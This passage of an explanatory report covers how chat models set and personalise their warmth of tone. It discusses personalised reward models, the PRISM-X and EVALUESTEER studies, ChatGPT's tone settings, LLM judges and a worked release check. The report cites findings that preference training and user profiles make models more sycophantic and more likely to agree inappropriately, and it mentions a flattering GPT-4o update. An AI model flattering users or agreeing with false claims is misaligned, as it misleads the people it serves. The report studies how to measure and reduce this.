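Here τ² is the variance between raters, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for this rater. If V is three times τ², the personal estimate gets a weight of one quarter. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for all raters, 23.7 with a separate fit for each rater, and 23.3 after moving the separate fits towards the average.

This correction accounts for severity but can't represent a tone threshold, because it doesn't change the order of the replies. The method correctly predicted 68.3% of comparisons both with and without the personal adjustments. To rank Plain above Effusive for a strict rater and below it for a tolerant one, the reward model itself has to score the replies differently for each rater.

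Training a separate reward model for each person would preserve the disagreement, but most people provide far too little data. *EXACT* (2026) tested such models on PRISM, and they predicted between 50% and 59% of choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model, where chance is 50%. The models were a baseline for a rival method, so the researchers may not have tuned them carefully, but the amount of data would limit them anyway. After filtering PRISM for people with enough data, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) had 1,287 users with an average of six conversations each. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and kept 131.

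Other methods learn several types of taste from all raters together and estimate only how strongly each type applies to each person. LoRe builds each rater's reward from a small set of shared components, one of which might favour reassurance and another brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends LoRe by separating what the whole population likes from individual differences, and reports more accurate predictions.

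In the invented example, a developer who knew every user's type could have the chat model give strict users Plain, middling users Friendly and tolerant users Effusive. Average liking would then be 5.85, compared with 3.8 if everybody got Friendly. Two comparisons, Friendly against Effusive and Friendly against Plain, are enough to identify a user's type if the user answers reliably.

If people choose their real favourite only 80% of the time, both answers are right in 64% of cases. Average liking is then about 4.7, assuming the model defaults to Friendly when the answers fit no type. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the average to about 5.5, but this requires ten comparisons per person about warmth alone. The version of PRISM that Raj used has about 19 preference pairs per person, and these cover every subject and every difference between replies.

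### A test with returning raters

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested conditioning on the people whose judgements had trained the model. They invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each had conversations with four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which:

- The *base* version had only the training that Meta had given it.
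- The *pooled* version had further training with DPO on everyone's PRISM judgements.
- The *personalised* version had the same kind of training but also learned a set of numbers for each person, which the program placed before that person's prompt.
- The *prompted* version had no further training and received a written description of the person instead.

In the personalised version, each person's numbers are a weighted mix of components shared by all raters. Training combines two penalties, one calculated with the person's own numbers and the other with a generic set. A new user gets the generic set, so the model applies the pool's overall preferences until it has more information about them.

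| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after conversation, compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Ratings ran from 0 to 100. The personalised version did best, but the pooled version achieved about three quarters of the same gain over the base version. The personalised version scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled version, and when participants ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between these two was too small to distinguish from chance. The prompted version did badly largely because its replies were shorter.

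This is the best evidence on conditioning because real people judged models trained on their own preferences. It suggests that the gain for general conversation is small, at least with this much data. The gain for tone alone could be larger. The original PRISM replies were under 50 words, which left little room for the reassurance that people disagree about, so the judgements may have shown little about tone thresholds. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation for the small gain, since 92% of participants said the description of their preferences they had written two years earlier still applied.

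Training on preferences also changed the models' manner. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the personalised and pooled versions together scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for "relationship-seeking", which means acting like a companion and encouraging an emotional connection. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Keeping raters' individual tastes doesn't by itself prevent excessive warmth or flattery, because many individuals reward them. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short test could harm them over a longer period.

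Noise also limits what a personalised model can learn. Participants rated the four models and ranked them after each set of conversations, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o, playing each participant, did much worse at predicting the person's favourite. It was right in 40.1% of cases after reading the person's conversations and in 32.3% after holding its own conversations, compared with 25% by chance.

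Researchers often test personalisation with simulated users like these. In this experiment, the simulated users correctly ranked the two versions with further training above the others, but the simulation based on the real conversations reversed the order of the personalised and pooled versions. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they also valued relationship-seeking less than people did. A developer who relied on them could misjudge both the benefit of personalisation and how much warmth people want.

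### Following a stated preference for warmth

A developer can describe a person's taste to the reward model in words instead of having it learn that taste from their choices. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Its 288 user profiles each combine a set of values from the World Values Survey with four style preferences: wordy or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote replies to questions on subjects such as family and immigration, and rewrote them in each style. In each of the test's 165,888 comparisons, the reward model has to choose the reply that suits the profile.

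Ghate and colleagues tested four LLM judges and two purpose-built reward models. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no profile to about 75% with the full profile, which included some 200 statements about the user's values. When the researchers supplied only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because they had kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 answered correctly under those conditions. The results still show that the models have trouble picking out the relevant part of a long profile.

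Accuracy was about 3 points lower for warmth than for the other styles, perhaps partly because the warm and cold replies were too similar. On an automatic measure of positive language that runs from −1 to 1, the warm replies averaged 0.97 and the cold ones 0.70, so even the cold replies used mostly positive words. The prompts were also about values, which may have drawn attention away from tone.

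Without a profile, the models tended to choose the colder reply, although the paper is inconsistent about whether all or only some did. This is a reason not to assume that every reward model favours warmth. But a formal tone may suit questions about immigration better than questions about a bad date, so the result may not apply to the San Francisco example.

When one reply matched only the profile's values and the other matched only its style, the models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. A reward model given the profile of a user who likes warmth might therefore favour a warm reply even when a colder one better reflects the user's beliefs.

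The user profiles are invented and offer only two levels of warmth. Neither level fits a middling rater, who likes Friendly more than both Plain and Effusive. EVALUESTEER therefore tests whether a reward model can favor more or less warmth to match a user, but not whether it can identify how much warmth is too much for that user.

### What people are willing to share

Methods that condition on the rater have to store information about each person, and people object to some kinds much more than others. Participants in PRISM-X rated six ways of personalising a model for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that ask people directly averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information. People were happiest to rate replies or state their preferences, and least happy for a model to use their physical responses or psychological traits.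 Chat history came in between because people thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

Demographic information seems to be a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. Conversations with the prompted models had an average rating of 52 when the description contained only demographics and 59 when it also summarised the person's preferences. The personalised version averaged 65. Raj compared raters' slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, gender and education. The only reliable link was between gender and one of the two adjustments, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

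A record of how someone likes to be comforted can be sensitive even if they supplied it willingly, because it may reveal that they are lonely or in distress. Ghate and colleagues say that systems using such profiles should get explicit permission, explain how they use the data, and let people inspect or delete it. They also warn that a model that adapts well to a person's values and style could be better at manipulating them.

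## Setting a default tone, offering controls and checking the result

Every chat model needs a default tone, because even a developer that personalises replies knows nothing about a new user. Preference training produces a default whether or not anyone chooses it. To set it deliberately, developers need a rule for deciding which tone is best when users disagree.

### Ways to choose the default

Following the majority is the easiest rule to apply. A developer shows people replies from two versions of a model and keeps the version more of them prefer. In the invented example, Effusive beats both other replies, so it would become the default. The main objection is that a narrow majority can outvote people with stronger feelings, such as the strict users.

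Choosing the tone with the highest average liking takes those feelings into account and makes Friendly the default. But the result depends on who is in the sample. With these likings, Effusive has a higher average than Friendly whenever the tolerant share of the pool is larger than the middling share plus twice the strict share. In the invented pool, the tolerant share is 55% and the other total is 65%, so Friendly has the higher average. If the pool had 15% strict and 60% tolerant raters, the other total would fall to 55% and Effusive would have the higher average. A developer who recruited slightly too few strict raters could therefore choose the wrong default. Averaging also gives more influence to people who exaggerate.

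A developer can instead limit the share of users who strongly dislike the default, for example to 5%. Users don't choose the default, which is a reason to give extra weight to those who strongly dislike it. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions over its tone.

Which tones are ruled out depends on what counts as a strong dislike. If it means a liking of −5 or lower, 20% of the invented pool strongly dislikes Effusive and nobody strongly dislikes Friendly. If any negative liking counts, Friendly also exceeds the limit, leaving only Plain. A strict limit therefore lets a small group impose a tone that nobody likes much. One compromise is to rule out the tones that exceed the limit and pick the remaining one with the highest average liking, which is Friendly under the −5 definition.

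The developer can also write down how the model should sound and train it to follow that norm, whatever raters prefer. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version gives the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". According to The Decoder, that version also says models should behave like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against sycophancy at the same level of authority as the rule against lying.

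A written norm has the advantage that outsiders can read and dispute it. It can also rule out a habit that most users enjoy but that harms them over time. The main objection is that it replaces users' taste with the developer's. A short norm may also fail to settle which tone to use, since both Friendly and Effusive could count as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Anthropic's wish for Claude to have a warm relationship with users is similarly compatible with either tone.

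A norm also has little effect if nobody tests for it. OpenAI published the line about praise in February 2025 but had no release test for sycophancy when it issued the flattering GPT-4o update that April.

Finally, the default can vary with the task, so that the model is warmer when a user is grieving than when they need help with a spreadsheet. This approach has better evidence behind it than any single level of warmth. People in the apology experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues wanted sympathy more after an offensive suggestion than after an invented reference, and the models that Shi and colleagues trained to adapt their tone stayed more honest than uniformly warm ones. The main objection is that the model has to guess what the user needs, and a wrong guess can produce lines like "you're not broken". People also disagree about the right tone for the same request, so the developer still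 needs one of the other rules for each kind of task.

### What users can change in ChatGPT

User controls make the default tone matter less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, when some users were already complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2. Each can be set to more, less or default. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, these settings apply across chats, and users can also adjust the use of emojis, headers and lists.

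OpenAI treats warmth and enthusiasm as separate qualities. More warmth means sounding kinder and more sincere, while more enthusiasm means showing more excitement and curiosity. To reduce either, ChatGPT is supposed to change only how the reply sounds, not its length or completeness.

OpenAI's example replies show how hard that is. For a request for tips on preparing for a job interview, the warmer and cooler examples are both 26 words long. The warmer one begins "You've got this" and gives three pieces of advice, while the cooler one gives five, including researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are illustrations from a help page, not a test of the product, but encouragement takes up words, so a reply of fixed length has less room for other content.

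ChatGPT also has a broader style setting, which OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* calls a personality. Besides the default, users can choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. The setting mainly affects conversation. If someone with Friendly selected asks for code or a draft email, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the needs of the task instead.

In the invented example, suppose "less" warmth gives Plain, the default gives Friendly and "more" gives Effusive. If every user picked their favourite, average liking would rise from 3.8 to 5.85, the same as with a perfectly personalised model. But a setting helps only the people who use it, and OpenAI's help pages don't include usage figures. If one in ten users of each type picked their favourite and the rest kept the default, the average would be only about 4.0.

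Average liking depends on which users change the setting as well as how many. Suppose half of the strict users switch to Plain and nobody else changes the setting. Average liking would be 4.0 with Friendly as the default and 4.3 with Effusive, because the users who switch are among those who most dislike Effusive. A developer could use this result to defend a default that divides people, provided the control is easy to find. However, someone who dislikes the tone may stop using the product before looking for the setting.

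A warmth setting also addresses some complaints better than others. Of the three people who rejected the San Francisco reply, Ana could choose "less". Ben, who objects to stock phrases, might get more of them by choosing "more". No single position would suit Chloe, who wants warmth only for some questions. A reviewer made a similar complaint in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. He liked a warmer ChatGPT, but he uses it both for dry office work and to pass the time, and he thought OpenAI hadn't "quite nailed" context.

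### Why a profile is riskier than a tone setting

A tone setting specifies how the model should speak. A profile describes the user, perhaps including their job, beliefs and worries, and the system may have inferred it from earlier conversations. Either can help a model match a user's taste, but a profile also shows the model which views the user holds, so the model can agree with them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this effect in 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each for a particular fictional user, and gave every model each message both with and without information about that user. As in their experiment with rubrics, they counted how often the model agreed when it should have objected.

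| Added before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long conversation that reveals a user's personal details | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 points |
| Profile of the same user, then the science conversation | +2.42 points |

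The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, so the cause was probably the information about the user rather than the extra text. This explanation fits the personal conversations less well, since they had an effect even when they came from a different user. The profile's effect was smaller when a long conversation separated it from the message.

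These figures don't estimate what happens in real products, because the users were fictional, the messages were written to elicit the behavior being measured, and real profiles may be sparse or wrong. The experiment also didn't test a tone setting, so it can't show that one is harmless.

OpenAI says that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't affect its capabilities or safety rules and only guides how it communicates, but its own examples suggest that the setting can also change the answer. The examples reply to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Professional reply is that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is that they can't conclude anything without more data. The Default reply, in a style that OpenAI describes as "clear and neutral", opens by reassuring the user that it is "totally normal to start spiraling a bit".

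ChatGPT also combines chosen settings with stored information. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can write custom instructions about themselves and how they want the model to respond. A saved memory can override the chosen personality, such as when it records a preference for serious replies. Developers could reduce the risk by storing the tone preference separately and withholding the rest of the profile when a question calls for correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles in such cases, but they did not test whether this works.

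### What to measure before release

A developer that changes the default should report results for each group of users as well as the average. The most useful groups are people with similar tone thresholds, identified from their choices rather than their age or education. Language is another useful division. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's style can sound stilted or overly literal in Japanese and Korean, and an average dominated by English conversations would hide that.

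Users should also be able to object to a tone, separately from choosing a favourite. The check could ask, "Is this tone so unpleasant that you would want to change it?" Without this question, a user who prefers Friendly to Effusive but minds neither would look the same as one who finds Effusive unbearable.

Testing only isolated replies would miss phrases that become irritating through repetition. The developer can have people hold several long conversations over a few weeks, ask them the same questions at the beginning and the end, and count how often stock openings recur. The Meta experiment showed that long conversations can also affect agreement. But because a profile had its largest effect when nothing separated it from the user's message, the developer needs to test the start of a conversation too.

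A test of tone should score warmth and agreement separately. For agreement, it could use the method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which a language model grades each reply. The grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or a matter of personal experience. It then rates the reply's agreeableness, as in the comparison of preference datasets, and flags the reply only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of 299 replies.

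To test a warmth setting, a developer could send the same messages at "less", "default" and "more", then have people rate the warmth of the replies while the grader scores agreement. If warmth rises and inappropriate agreement stays the same, the setting changes only the tone of the replies. If both rise, it also changes their substance. The messages should include true claims, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would pass the test.

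### Why LLM judges are a poor substitute for divided users

LLM judges are much cheaper than human raters, but they tend to pick a winner even when human raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge prompt from Chatbot Arena on response pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
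|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite replies | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs that divided raters as about pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when preferences diverged, but not when the disagreement was strong. A judge that consistently favored warmth could choose the warmer response in nearly all pairs like Friendly and Effusive, even though only 55% of people would prefer it.

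In divided pairs where both replies refused a request, the judge preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help in 76.7% of cases, and the other in 11.6%. A model that refused in a different but equally defensible way would score badly. Zhang and colleagues did not test warmth, but a judge could penalise a plain tone in the same way.

They suggest using a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to find divisive prompts, then removing those prompts from benchmarks or examining them separately. Removing them makes sense for a benchmark of general ability, but in a check on tone they are the prompts that matter most, and the developer should send them to human raters.

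Using several LLM judges doesn't solve the problem either, because disagreement among them is weak evidence that people would disagree. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compared 17 small open models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries, and measured how unpredictable the scores remained after adjusting for severity and the difficulty of each question. The models and people agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but hardly at all about which particular judgements were difficult (0.15). With only expert raters and the larger models, agreement about quality rose to 0.69, but agreement about difficulty was only about 0.09.

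Judges also differ in severity, which affects any question with an absolute answer, such as whether a tone is overdone. Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch model to place nine language models on a scale set by human raters of hate speech. All nine were less severe than the median human. A high score in this study means more hateful, so low severity means that the models flagged hateful features more readily than people did. Across a larger set of 33, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

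Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models reliably less likely to give a high score. For one of them, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half. These results are for hate speech, and a model that readily flags hateful comments may not readily flag effusive replies. But they show that the share of replies judged "overdone" can depend on the model used as the judge and the order of the questions.

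Severity can also change when a provider updates the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the most and least severe judges were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 correlated similarly with human scores. Each of the five version changes shifted a judge's severity, by up to 133 points. One judge became unavailable during the study.

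A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two replies, but not when a developer compares a new judge's scores for this year's chat model with an old judge's scores for last year's. Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of essays and having the judge mark them again on a schedule. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts. For tone, the fixed set could contain replies ranging from plain to effusive that people have already rated. Sunkavalli also found that asking a judge for each score in a separate request halved the tendency for one overall impression to influence every score, which is a good reason to ask for warmth and agreement separately. Asking the same question repeatedly made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

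### What vibe-testing adds

Many users judge a new model by trying it on their own tasks and seeing how it feels, which they call *vibe-testing*. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar when they said the April 2025 update felt slightly off. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about the practice and collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, videos and forums. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the figures don't describe users in general.

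Itzhak and colleagues found that people adapt what they ask and how they judge the answer. The criteria in the public comparisons included tone, clarity, trust and fit with the person's work. To imitate this, the researchers had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as a particular kind of user might ask them, then had LLM judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view.

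Personalising the problems could reverse which model won. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. Its win rate was 6% when the problems were reworded but not personalised. The judges' choices matched those of six human annotators fairly well on the original prompts, but the same check was inconclusive on the personalised prompts, so part of the reversal may reflect the judges' own preferences.

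The experiment covered only coding, but its method would also suit tone. A set of test prompts could include three versions of the San Francisco question: one from someone who has just had a bad date, one from a researcher studying the city's population, and the original, which gives no clue to the user's mood. A model that opens all three answers with the same reassurance is not adapting its tone to the user. The developer can also repeat the comparison on the next version with the same prompts, which a casual vibe test doesn't allow.

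### A worked release check

Suppose Friendly represents the current version of a chat model and Effusive the new one. The developer recruits 400 users in the same proportions as the invented pool. Each user reads a reply from both versions without knowing which is which, chooses one, rates how much they like each, and marks any tone they strongly object to. A strong objection means a liking of −5 or lower.

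| Users | Number | Prefer the new version | Change in liking | Object strongly to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 0% | −6 | 100% |
| Middling | 100 | 0% | −3 | 0% |
| Tolerant | 220 | 100% | +3 | 0% |
| All | 400 | 55% | −0.3 | 20% |

Nobody objects strongly to the current version. The rules for choosing a default lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Evidence | Decision |
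|---|---|---|
| Majority taste | 55% prefer the new version | Release |
| Highest average liking | 3.5 for the new version, 3.8 for the current one | Keep the current version |
| No more than 5% object strongly | 20% object strongly | Keep the current version |
| Written norm against unrequested praise | The new version praises users unprompted | Keep the current version |
| Tone that varies with the task | The totals don't separate tasks | Test each kind of request |

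With 400 users, the developer can be more confident that strong objections far exceed the 5% limit than that most users prefer the new version. Allowing for chance in who took part, the true share who object strongly is between about 16% and 24%. The share who prefer the new version could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 60%, so the majority is barely distinguishable from an even split. The change in average liking could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.1, and the developer would need about 600 users to be reasonably sure that it is negative.

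To apply the last rule, the developer has to look at each type of request separately. Suppose half of the comparisons involved requests for comfort, where 70% of users preferred the new version and 8% objected strongly. The other half involved requests for information, where 40% preferred it and 32% objected strongly. Following the majority for each type of request would mean using the new tone only for comfort. The 5% limit on strong objections would still rule out the new tone for both.

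The developer could also keep Friendly as the default and let users choose Effusive if they want more warmth. If all the tolerant users chose it and nobody else changed the setting, average liking would rise from 3.8 to 5.45, and no strict user would see Effusive responses. Before offering Effusive, the developer should check how often it agrees with false claims, because the users who choose it would be the least likely to complain about flattery.
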